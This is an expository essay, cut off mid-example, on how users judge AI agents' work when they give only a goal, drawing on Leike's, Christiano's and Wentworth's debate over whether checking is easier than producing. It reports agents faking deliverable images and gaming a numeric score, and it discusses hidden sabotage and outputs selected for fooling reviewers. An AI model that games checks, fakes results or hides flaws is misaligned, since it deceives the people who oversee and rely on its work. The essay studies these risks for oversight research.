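# Judging AI-made solutions when the user specified only the goal

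## What a user leaves undecided by giving only a goal

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that plans its own actions and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to reach a goal set by a person. Current agents can produce a working program, a set of drawings, a business plan or a mathematical proof from a sentence or two of instruction. The person who asked for the work must then decide whether to accept it, often knowing little about how the agent made it or what else it could have made. Several fields study how well people make that decision, including human–computer interaction, software engineering, economics and AI safety research on human oversight.

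Economists call the person who hands over a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. The principal sets the goal and must judge the result. When the agent is an AI system, the principal is its user. The artifact is whatever the agent delivers, such as code, a design, a plan or a proof. The agent makes a design choice wherever it picks one of several solutions that would meet the stated goal.

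### Steps, plans and goals

The number of design choices left to the agent depends on what the user delegates. A programmer who delegates steps already knows the method and leaves only the small actions to the machine. In code completion, for example, the programmer begins a line and the tool proposes the rest. Because the programmer has already decided everything larger than the line, they can fairly easily spot a proposal that departs from what they intended.

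A user who delegates a plan decides the method and the main features of the result in writing, and the agent builds it. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) notes that some professional developers write such plans themselves. Others use a planning mode, in which the agent drafts the plan and the developer reads and edits it before work starts.

In goal-level delegation, the user specifies only an objective and leaves both the method and the design to the agent. The same tool can be used at all three levels of delegation, so its label doesn't determine which one applies. For example, a developer who approves a drafted plan without reading it has in effect delegated a goal.

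A goal stated in ordinary language always leaves some choices to the agent. Most of these, such as variable names, don't matter to anyone, but problems arise when the user would have cared about the choice. Kasibatla and colleagues use "decision" only for choices about how a feature behaves, each small enough for a user to understand at a glance and concrete enough to check in the code.

They illustrate the problem with an invented user, Nikos, who is building a website to manage the papers submitted to a conference. One page shows all the details of a paper, and Nikos wants to add access control, meaning rules about which users can see which details. He gives that goal to an ordinary planning agent, which returns a long plan in prose and pseudocode. One line reads, "Reviewer identities should be hidden from authors to ensure a blind review process." Nikos accepts the plan without changes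 because that is easiest.

The agent has now made reviewing single-blind. Authors do not learn who reviewed their papers, but reviewers can see who wrote the papers they are reading. Under double-blind review, the common alternative, reviewers do not learn the authors' names either. Nikos does not notice that the agent made this choice, or that it was worth thinking about. In a parallel version of the story, a different system asks him whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, and he remembers that he wanted double-blind review.

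This scenario is made up, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen. It is instructive because the choice is so simple. Nikos runs the conference, understands both arrangements, and could have decided between them in seconds, but nothing prompted him to think of it.

### Three questions about a finished artifact

Suppose the agent builds what the plan describes, and Nikos asks whether it is any good. That question covers at least three separate ones, which need different evidence.

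Nikos can check whether the artifact meets the stated goal without any other information. He can log in as an author, open a paper and look for the reviewers' names. He can also log in as an outsider and confirm that he can't get in.

A solution can achieve the user's goal and still violate requirements that nobody stated. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, describes an agent that has to fix a bug in a code repository. The fix may work but break compatibility with older versions, open a security hole or remove an unrelated function, none of which the user had thought to forbid. The paper therefore separates the question of whether the goal was achieved from which preferences the agent should respect and what side effects it caused. On the conference site, Nikos would want administrators to see every detail of every paper, but he did not mention them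 in his instruction. He can test for this if he thinks of it. Otherwise, he will probably learn of any problem when an administrator can't open a paper and tells him.

A user cannot determine by inspecting the artifact, however thoroughly, whether it is better than the options the agent did not show. Nikos could try every page in every role, read the code line by line, and find that the access rules work. Logged in as a reviewer, he would see an author's name at the top of a paper, but nothing on the page would indicate that the name could have been hidden. To see this as a choice, he would have to know about double-blind review from somewhere else. Even then, he would need to know what a double-blind site would have been like, such as whether reviewers could still declare conflicts of interest or whether authors' names would leak through the uploaded files. Tests that the agent derives from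 its own plan would not help, since they would check the single-blind rule and pass.

There is no sharp line between unstated requirements and unseen options. Nikos had wanted double-blind review but forgot to say so, so his case is partly one of an unstated requirement. Another organiser given the same website might never have heard of double-blind review. The agent would not have gone against any wish of hers, but she might prefer double-blind review once someone described it.

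### Judging without a picture of a good result

Research on interfaces offers one explanation for why a competent person would fail to think of the alternative. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Donald Norman's classic 1988 framework as two gulfs between people and their tools. In the gulf of execution, a user knows what they want but cannot work out how to make the system do it. In the gulf of evaluation, the user cannot interpret what the system has done.

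Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that language models open another gulf. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between having an initial intention and writing a prompt that accounts for what the model could do and gets a high-quality result. Designers have mostly taken for granted the second of the seven stages in Norman's model of interaction, forming an intention. Someone who clicks the "bold" button has already decided to make the text bold, but someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" into a chatbot may have decided very little. They divide the gulf into three gaps: not knowing what the task should be, how to instruct the model, or what to expect of the output.

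The last of these, which they call the intentionality gap, bears most directly on judgement. A person who writes the toast unaided plans, drafts and revises it, and in doing so works out how long and how funny it should be and whether to mention the golf. A user who states only the goal skips this work and starts by evaluating the result. Such users lack what Subramonyam and colleagues call "internal cognitive benchmarks", so they have trouble answering "Can the LLM do better?" Better feedback from the system would narrow Norman's gulf of evaluation but would not by itself close this gap, because users like Nikos can already read what is on the screen but haven't worked out what a good toast would contain.

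The first output may also keep users from considering alternatives. People tend to fixate on early solutions, their own or others', and refine them instead of looking for different ones. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that users with the least developed intentions may fixate most, since they know least about what else would be desirable. If so, a single polished artifact can narrow the search when the user most needs to widen it.

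The paper draws this theory from earlier work in cognitive science and applies it to three existing interfaces. It does not measure how much worse people judge solutions when they have not planned the task themselves. According to the paper, envisioning takes effort, so stating only the goal and accepting the result can be sensible when a satisfactory answer is enough. That is the case for most toasts, but it may not be for a conference's access rules.

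A separate failure is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's faulty output when one's own checking should have caught the fault. Trusting an agent that turns out to be right is not over-reliance, and neither is skipping a check that would have been more trouble than the likely error. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them highly experienced, and found conditions that encourage it. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it run and reviewed what it had made. But they found agent-written code hard to review, and some resorted to treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers,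 and interviews cannot show how many faults the developers missed. Less experienced users would presumably do worse, since these developers were well placed to check.

Nikos was partly over-reliant, since he approved the plan without closely reading it, including the line about blind review. But a conscientious organiser who read that line could also have passed over it, because "a blind review process" sounds complete to anyone who isn't thinking at that moment of the two kinds of blind review. More diligence remedies over-reliance, but it helps much less when a judge doesn't know what to look for.

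### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Judging mattered less when agents rarely delivered acceptable work, but that has changed fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The professionals who originally did the work needed a median of 11.5 hours per project. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. The Decoder reported that the leading score had reached 16.1% by the middle of 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for the new Fable model.

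When only 2.5% of AI deliverables were acceptable, a client who rejected all of them unseen would have been right 39 times out of 40. At 41.3%, a client who rejects everything discards good work about two times in five, and one who accepts everything gets more bad work than good, so someone has to review the work. Agents are still not dependable at every kind of task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

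The index's human graders read the client's brief and the input files, then compare the AI's deliverable with one that a paid professional made for the same brief. They judge whether the AI's version satisfies the brief at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three graders vote on each project, and in the original study an evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists for each project but found them inadequate, especially in design, where a deliverable could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

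So the graders have a finished alternative to compare against, which Nikos lacked. Ordinary users don't have a professional's version either, since they usually use an agent to avoid paying for one. The score therefore measures how often agents produce acceptable work, but it is little evidence of how often a client who sees only the agent's work could tell whether it is acceptable.

Even with the reference at hand, graders agreed more often on some judgments than on others. They agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a deliverable, but nearly all the deliverables failed, many for obvious reasons. About 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. When graders had to say which of two AI deliverables was better, or call them equal, agreement fell to 56.9%, against 33% by chance. They seldom contradicted each other outright, and the two agreement figures are not strictly comparable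 because one task offered more answers. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on acceptance to fall as the work grew more complex. They also excluded types of work that were hard to grade on their platform, including back-end development, which covers much of a website's access control.

Surface inspection can also mislead. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the mid-2026 results, one agent submitted faked images of a 3D model, and someone could detect the faking only by opening the model and examining its geometry. The Center for AI Safety had also tried using AI systems as graders, but these graders overestimated the success of two newer agents by factors of roughly 2.5 and 3.

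### The competing views

People disagree about how serious this problem is. Optimists argue that recognising a good solution takes much less skill than finding one, so users can safely delegate work well beyond what they could do themselves. Critics reply that users cannot judge a solution on considerations they never thought of, however carefully they examine it. Economists have studied a version of this problem in which principals do not know all the options open to their agents.

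People who accept this criticism disagree about the remedy. Some would judge the agent by its record and its behavior in tests instead of judging its work, much as patients choose a surgeon without being able to assess the operation. Others would give the human judge help from additional AI systems, which could look for faults or argue the opposing case. A third proposal is for the agent to identify the key choices and ask the user to make them, preferably before it builds anything.

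## The case that judging a solution is easier than producing it

Jan Leike, who co-led an alignment team at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, made the best-known case that judging a solution is easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he proposed that AI systems do most of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, while people concentrate on evaluating that research. His plan depends on the principle that "Evaluation is easier than generation". If this holds, people can make good use of research they could not have done themselves, and a user can do the same with an agent's code or designs.

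The claim is about relative difficulty, since judging a solution may take skill and time and still take far less of both than producing one. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, defended a similar view in the online discussion of an earlier post by Leike, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He thought the gap in difficulty was clearest in mathematics, large in physics and computer science, and small in fields where everything depends on complicated judgments. He put alignment research somewhere in the middle.

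### Problems with a short check

Leike's first example comes from the theory of computation, which makes the idea exact. A decision problem asks a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether a number has a factor below some limit. The problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. More precisely, there must be a checking procedure V and a polynomial p such that the answer for an input x is yes exactly when V accepts x together with some string w, called a certificate, of length at most p(|x|), where |x| is the length of x. V must run in time polynomial in |x|. The definition requires that a certificate exist but doesn't limit how hard it is to find.

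Someone looking for a factor of 8,051 between 2 and 89 by hand can try each prime in turn. The first 22 primes all leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Someone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051, even if they had no idea how to find it. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. A computer multiplies two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in any reasonable time.

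Searches sometimes have shortcuts. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can factor it as (90 − 7)(90 + 7) without trying divisors one by one. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in polynomial time, and P equals NP if every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Leike notes that most computer scientists believe P does not equal NP. If they are right, a large class of problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find, at least in the hardest cases. Nobody has proved this, and even a proof would leave open whether factoring has a fast method.

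A certificate that a solution meets a target also doesn't show that the solution is the best possible. A courier who wants a route through 30 towns shorter than 900 kilometres can check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but nobody knows of a short certificate that would always let her confirm that no shorter route exists. Nikos, the conference organiser, faces the same limit if he wonders whether the agent could have built a better site, and he also has no agreed measure, like kilometres, for comparing sites.

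### Evidence from everyday judgement

Most of Leike's evidence is informal. Spectators can tell who is winning a soccer match and admire a good pass, though few could play at that level. Buyers can say which of two smartphones they prefer without being able to build either. Employers spend far less effort assessing work than their employees do producing it. Leike argues that if these assessments were uninformative, promotions and firings would be close to random, and companies that skipped assessment would outcompete the rest.

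These examples show that the gap is common, but they come from settings that favour the judge. People designed sports with scoreboards and rules that spectators could follow, and Leike himself says a game would hardly be worth watching otherwise. The smartphone buyer can compare several finished phones and read plenty of reviews explaining what to look for. Leike contrasts phones with nutritional supplements, where buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out what a pill contains and low-quality products often flood the market.

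Leike's only figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which once had two committees review the same papers independently. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12. The committees nevertheless agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and he puts agreement on accepting the most highly rated papers at 94%. The 77% is less impressive than it looks because most submissions are rejected, and two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 62% of the time. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard. Leike accepts this limit and claims only that reviewing is easier than writing a paper that gets into the conference.

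Software bugs are the example closest to the situation of an agent's user. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) observed that people are poor at finding bugs, which is why so much software has them. But if someone names the faulty line and an input that makes it go wrong, a programmer can often confirm the bug easily. The bug report works much like a certificate. Nikos, too, could have confirmed the problem with his site at once if someone had pointed it out.

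Someone or something still has to find the fault, and a program with no reported bugs may have many. Leike hoped other AI systems would find such faults, though his team's first test of whether an AI critic helped people judge code was inconclusive.

### What the judge needs

Leike's examples work because the judge knows what counts as success, can see the evidence in the artifact or its effects, and can reject a poor result and ask for another. He mentions several exceptions, which tend to arise when one of these conditions fails.

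Nikos knows the criterion for the goal he stated, so he can test in a few minutes whether authors see reviewers' names, whereas writing the access rules himself might take days. The optimists are plainly right here. For double-blind review, he needs only a reminder, but an organiser who had never heard of it would first need an explanation. In a more technical example from Leike, a malicious AI system writes code for training another model and plants a hidden weakness by controlling only the random numbers. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it.

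Learning what a good solution requires can take more effort than producing one. In the discussion of Leike's earlier post, Christiano said there was "basically no question" that recognising a good cryptographic system is easier than inventing one. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers spent decades discovering the kinds of attack a cipher has to withstand, and Dai guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much effort. Judging a cipher is easy for someone who already has this knowledge, but a user who delegates a goal in an unfamiliar field may lack the equivalent knowledge.

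Anyone who logs in under different roles can see much of the evidence about the conference site, but not all of it. A page can hide an author's name while the server still sends it to the reviewer's browser, where the reviewer can read it with the built-in developer tools. Nikos would see a correct page and conclude that the rule worked. Other faults appear only with time. Leike discusses a hypothetical drug designed by an AI system that can't explain why it works. The drug's side effects develop too slowly for a trial to detect.

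Leike also leaves open how much easier judging is when the judge can't try out the solution. Nikos can safely run his site with a few invented papers, but someone who suspects that code contains an attack has to read it before running it. Leike thinks it might then be easier to rewrite the program than to find a well-hidden flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a particular kind of behaviour.

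When a judge can ask for another attempt, a cautious judge is more useful than an accurate one who is slightly too generous. Leike wrote in the same discussion that wrongly rejecting good proposals does less harm than accepting bad ones, because an AI system can always produce more. Suppose that one in ten of an agent's attempts is good, and that the judge accepts half of the good ones and 1% of the bad. About 85% of the accepted attempts will be good, and it will take about 17 attempts on average to get each acceptance. If the judge instead accepts 20% of the bad attempts, only about 22% of the accepted attempts will be good, and making more attempts won't raise that share.

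Nikos can easily send his site back until the conference opens. After that, reviewers will have seen the authors' names and can't forget them. Even before then, he will ask for another version only if he notices something wrong with the first, so being able to reject the work helps him little with a choice he never considered.

### If people could not judge proposals at all

Leike made a different kind of supporting argument in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He wrote that if proposals for alignment were no easier to evaluate than to generate, "we're in pretty big trouble", because people with good proposals would struggle to convince anyone to adopt them. The comment also appears in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum, which identifies him as its author. He repeated the argument in his December post and in the 2023 talk, where he added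 that everyone would have to wait until everyone else had the same idea.

The argument applies well beyond alignment research. A client who can't judge a website built by an agent would have the same trouble with one built by a contractor. Yet people have long commissioned work they could not do themselves, and anyone who thinks judgement is hopeless has to explain why this has worked as well as it has. One explanation is that clients often judge the contractor's reputation instead of the work. Leike considered relying on people who had made good proposals on other problems, but thought this would run into much the same difficulties.

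The argument is incomplete as a reason for optimism. It shows that a failure of judgement would hurt human research too, but that doesn't make the failure less likely. Dai replied that the opposite failure was more probable, because people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws and so might adopt a bad proposal. Another participant pointed out that a human researcher's proposal may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected it for looking sound when it isn't. Reviewers rely partly on a colleague's good faith, and may not be able to rely on an AI system in the same way.

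### Work chosen because it wins approval

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their output. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion that choosing strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This can happen even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because training will tend to favour a flawed result if it wins approval as readily as a sound one and takes less work. The judge who used to accept 1% of bad attempts may come to accept 20%, despite being just as careful, because the bad attempts have become more convincing. Christiano replied that fooling people is clearly easier when evaluations are short, but that with long evaluations and informed critics, doing good work soon becomes easier than fooling people.

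Leike accepted much of the objection. He thought the strong claim, that people working alone will never accept a bad proposal, was unlikely to be true. He put his hopes in a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was less hopeful about philosophy, where he wasn't sure that evaluation is always easier. He wrote that it is easy to imagine an AI system writing a charismatic manifesto that is hard to refute, and much harder to imagine it doing the same with technical claims in mathematics.

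In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that training on human feedback would not scale because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. He said that reviewers faced with the output of millions of virtual researchers would miss many important bugs. Still, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) again claimed that evaluation is easier than generation, "in particular for alignment research".

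Leike takes a narrower position in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He is more optimistic about alignment than before, but he does not restate the principle. He writes that people can still read and understand what models produce, and that many current methods will stop working in the same way once people can't. He also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult work without a clear measure of success, even though his team spent much of 2025 on them. He expects people to be able to follow an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability because alignment is "our domain of expertise after all". A user who delegates a goal outside their own expertise can't count on being able to follow the work.

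The effort of judging solutions also matters more when producing them is cheap, even if judging remains the easier task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of a Claude model that worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, on how to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model's best possible result, and the Claude copies recovered 97%. Anthropic suggests that evaluation, rather than a shortage of ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

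The researchers deliberately chose a problem with a single numerical score, but some of the agents still gamed that score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another ran code against tests to find out whether it was right, although the strong model was supposed to predict this. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Anthropic says that people can still work out what the agents did and why, but the agents' ideas could become much harder to verify.

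## The case that users cannot check for what they never thought of

John Wentworth, who objected that Leike's plan would reward work that fools the reviewer, also disputes the principle behind the plan. He uses an argument from the theory of computation to show that judging a solution can be harder than producing one. His other argument, about ordinary purchases, is much closer to the situation of an agent's user.

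### Programs that halt

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), Wentworth argues that the belief that P differs from NP implies only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, since every problem in NP has solutions that are quick to check. That doesn't establish how many of the tasks people give an agent are easy to check.

His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends, but it can be very hard to decide whether someone else's program halts. For example, a few lines of code can search through the positive whole numbers and stop on finding a, b, c and an exponent n greater than 2 such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This program halts only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and mathematicians took about 350 years to prove the theorem true.

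No single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts or runs forever. Suppose a procedure H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist. The proof rules out only a method that works on all programs. For many programs, such as one that prints "hello", the answer is obvious.

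Christiano's reply relies on those obvious cases. He compares the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can pour twelve inches. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one instead of measuring it. Likewise, a client who wants a program that halts can send back any program whose behaviour is unclear. Another participant in the discussion added that the client can demand a proof with the program and reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

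This is a good answer when the judge can tell that a case is unclear. Wentworth replied that a producer under pressure to win approval is in effect searching for cases the judge gets wrong. A judge fooled by a faulty program doesn't doubt it, and so has no reason to ask for another.

They also disagreed about how thorough a judge has to be. Wentworth said that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He expected almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant death. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. He agreed that checking arbitrary software for security holes is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to search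 everywhere. But like Leike, he thought a hole is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

Confirming that an artifact has a fault is a different problem from confirming that it has none, as the notation used for NP shows. Let F(x, w) mean that w demonstrates a fault in the artifact x, as an input that crashes a program does. A single w for which F(x, w) holds proves the artifact faulty, but the artifact is sound only if F(x, w) fails for every w, which no single example can show. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form a class called co-NP, and most computer scientists believe that it differs from NP. If so, some sound artifacts have no short proof of their soundness. After Christiano had left the discussion, another participant raised the practical difficulty that people can keep fixing the faults an AI system names, but still need some reason to believe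 it when it reports that nothing is wrong.

Neither man had much evidence on how common the hard cases are. Wentworth argued that people would mostly fail to notice them, so a shortage of known examples proves little. Christiano answered that researchers could look for faults that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, and could use software as a test because an attack either works or doesn't. He had looked at some results from a contest for innocent-looking code with a malicious purpose, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once someone pointed it out. That supports his claim about confirming faults, but doesn't show that they would have found the trick unaided.

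### Household goods and hired programmers

Wentworth's second argument, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), draws on things he has bought for his house, including a keyboard, a refrigerator and a desk chair. If he researched one of them in depth, he expects he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't notice it when buying because he didn't know what to pay attention to, so the manufacturer had little reason to spend money on fixing it. This argument doesn't depend on any limit of computation.

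One of Wentworth's examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which he and Christiano had argued about at length. The machine cools the air in front of it, but it also blows indoor air out of the window, and warm air leaks into the house to replace it. A buyer standing in front of the machine feels the cold air and may never think about the warm air. Wentworth's other example is a badly placed screen. People don't notice that they are tilting their heads to see it, and hours later they have sore necks and don't know why.

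Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, described a similar incentive in 1832, in a chapter available as HackerNoon's *On the Influence of Verification on Price*. Shoppers could judge loaf sugar almost at a glance, so its price was uniform and grocers made little money on it. Tea was hard to judge and easy to adulterate, and grocers were keenest to sell it. Babbage also wrote that the government had built its own flour mills because producing flour cost less than checking the flour it bought.

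Wentworth's closest parallel to an AI agent is a contractor who sends him a large amount of code for part of an app. He wants to know whether the code does what he wants and whether it has security holes. In principle he could use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification. But he would first have to know what he wants and then state it in a formal language, and he says that stating it usually takes at least as much work as writing the code.

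Asking for another attempt doesn't remove this difficulty. One participant observed that a customer with vague ideas may realize after much discussion that an app isn't what they wanted, and still not know what to ask for. Another, who reviews colleagues' code, could approve a finished feature much faster than build it, but often couldn't tell whether it was the right feature without knowing the plan for the whole project.

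Paying an expert to do the checking helps only if the client can recognise an expert. In an earlier essay, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth supposes that someone may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years. Jeff Bezos could afford to pay, but he couldn't pick that person out from the thousands who wrongly believe they know how.

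Several people thought the household examples missed the point. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that he and Christiano claim only that verification is easier than generation, while Wentworth was attacking the claim that verification is easy. Shah doesn't much care whether his refrigerator has hidden defects unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center gave examples similar to Leike's smartphones, such as a water bottle that he can tell doesn't leak but couldn't make. A third participant said researching popular products had mostly revealed clever features they hadn't known about.

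Shah is right about the comparison with doing the work oneself, since a user who can't build a website may be much better off with a flawed one than with none. But that doesn't help the user decide whether to accept a particular site, which is the decision Wentworth's argument addresses. Wentworth's claim about most household goods is much less secure. He offered a few examples and no survey, and agreed that testing the claim would be possible but very costly. Christiano did not reply to the post, and Xu thought it misdescribed Christiano's views. Christiano regards hiring, for instance, as a hard verification problem.

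### Choosing the best-looking of 100 designs

Hidden flaws can be rare among the designs an agent might produce but common among those that users accept. Suppose an agent could build 100 versions of Nikos's conference site that all pass the tests he thinks of. In ten of them, the server doesn't check who is asking for a paper, so anyone who guesses a paper's web address can download it. Nikos can't see this flaw, but skipping the check makes the pages load faster, so each of the ten looks better to him than any of the other 90.

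If he receives one of the 100 at random, it has a 10% chance of having the flaw, but the best-looking one always has it.

Milder selection gives results in between. If the agent draws k of the designs at random and delivers the best-looking one, the chance of a flaw is 1 − C(90, k)/C(100, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. That chance is 42% when k is 5, 67% when k is 10 and 90% when k is 20. Nikos is equally careful every time, but a larger draw is more likely to include a flawed design that looks better than the sound ones.

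Nikos may never see this competition. It can happen during training on human ratings, or when an agent writes several drafts and submits the one most likely to please. He can also cause it himself by following Christiano's advice. If he keeps asking for another version until one loads fast enough to satisfy him, and only the ten flawed sites do, he will end up with a flawed one.

The result depends on the flaw making a design look better. Suppose each flawed design is r times as likely as each sound one to be the best-looking of the 100. The winner then has the flaw with probability 10r/(10r + 90), which is 25% if r is 3. If the flaw has no effect on appearance, r is 1 and the probability is 10%, the same as for a random pick, however many designs compete. If careless work tends to look careless too, r might be one half, and choosing by appearance would cut the risk to about 5%.

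That last case is why judging by appearance often works. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham points out that better books tend to have better covers, so a reader can learn something from the cover. If language models let anyone make a good cover easily, readers have to rely more on other signals, such as the author's reputation. In the example of the 100 designs, easier polish would move r from below 1 towards 1, which weakens a useful signal but doesn't favour the flawed designs. r rises above 1 only if the flaw itself makes the work more attractive. Leaving something out can easily do that, since a program that doesn't handle errors is shorter and a budget without maintenance is lower.

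### Faults and omissions

Some faults lie in what an artifact contains, such as a wrong formula in a spreadsheet. A reviewer who works through every cell will at least look at that formula, though they may not recognise the mistake. They also know where to look and when the search is complete.

An omission leaves no cell or line to look at. If the conference site makes no backups, every page can work until the disk fails and the reviews are lost. Nikos could discover the problem beforehand only by asking whether there are backups, and nothing on the site would prompt him to ask. He has to compare the site with his own mental list of what a good site contains.

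Suppose a good site needs twelve things and Nikos can think of eight. However long he spends on the comparison, he can't detect that any of the other four is missing. More care helps him check for the eight and find faults in what is present. He needs experience, or help from someone who has it, to think of more.

*Why Great Products Fail* (Simester, 2016) describes buyers who knew of few things to look for in a product. When Aqualisa launched a much better shower in Britain, customers didn't buy it at first. They were used to low water pressure and didn't realise that a better shower was possible, so they saw no reason to look for one. They could judge their old showers by the standards they had, and they could presumably have felt the difference by trying the new one.

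An omission can be easy to recognise once someone mentions it, and Christiano's point about named faults applies here too. Nikos can ask the agent to show him a backup and restore it. He might also think to ask after seeing a second site with a page for restoring old data. An agent that delivers only one design gives him no such comparison, and economists have modelled agents who deliberately withhold options. Some omissions are obvious without any prompting, such as a site with no way to log in.

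### Where the disagreement stands

Xu accused Wentworth of inferring that most important properties are hard to verify from the fact that some properties are. Wentworth said he didn't need the stronger claim. He argued that if people's survival depends on an AI system having a property they can't verify, they can't safely delegate the work of ensuring that property, however many others they can check. He gave deception as an example. Xu thought people could detect some kinds of deception and use what they learned to look for subtler kinds.

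For most users the stakes are lower and the weaker claim matters less. A conference site with one hidden defect is usually still worth having, so to decide whether to delegate, Nikos needs to know how often such defects occur and how bad they are, not just that they are possible.

Recent writers on both sides agree that how well people can check a solution depends on the kind of work. In *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), Mochen Yang counts code and mathematics among the tasks where checking is easier than solving, because people can run code and check calculations with other tools. Yang adds that tests can verify a large system only to an extent. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), is fairly optimistic about judging research that experiments can test, since people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He is more worried about conceptual research,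 which people can often check only by thinking about it.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, stated the pessimistic view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). People overseeing a system less capable than themselves can read a record of what it did, decide whether anything was wrong and correct it. They can't rely on this method when the system is smarter than they are, because its actions may be too complex to understand and the problems too subtle to catch. Hubinger, like Leike, thought that people could still understand what current models do. He wrote that they needed help with long records mainly because of their length.

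Hubinger was writing about experts overseeing AI systems, but for a user outside their own field, the difficulty can begin as soon as the agent knows more than they do. Nikos might never ask about the missing server check, which a security specialist would probably raise within minutes.

Christiano accepts that a careful judge will miss some faults, and Wentworth accepts that many properties are easy to check. They disagree about how often the judge can't see the qualities that matter, and about how strongly training and competition select producers for winning approval. If important qualities are rarely hidden and selection is weak, a user like Nikos faces a risk close to the 10% of a random pick. Wentworth thinks hidden defects are normal in most goods, and that pressure for approval steers producers towards whatever the judge overlooks.

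## What economic theory says about agents who know more options

The manufacturers Wentworth describes leave flaws in their products because buyers don't notice the flaws. An agent who knows the options better than the principal has a more direct advantage, because he can choose which options to mention. Economists have worked out when he benefits from withholding options and what sort of contract would lead him to disclose them. They had brokers and purchasing managers in mind, and their models only partly fit an AI agent.

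### The delegation problem

Bengt Holmström defined the delegation problem in 1980. A principal needs a decision made, and an agent will learn something about the circumstances that she won't. In the standard version, she can't pay him extra for deciding well. She can only choose beforehand which actions he may take, called the delegation set. A small set stops him from indulging his own tastes but also from using what he learns.

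Suppose a factory owner sends an employee to buy a machine. Each machine has a power rating y. The job needs a power θ, which economists call the state. θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the employee will find it out before he buys. The owner wants the rating to match the job, so her loss is (y − θ)². The employee always prefers a slightly more powerful machine, rated θ + 0.1, so his loss is (y − θ − 0.1)². The 0.1 is his bias.

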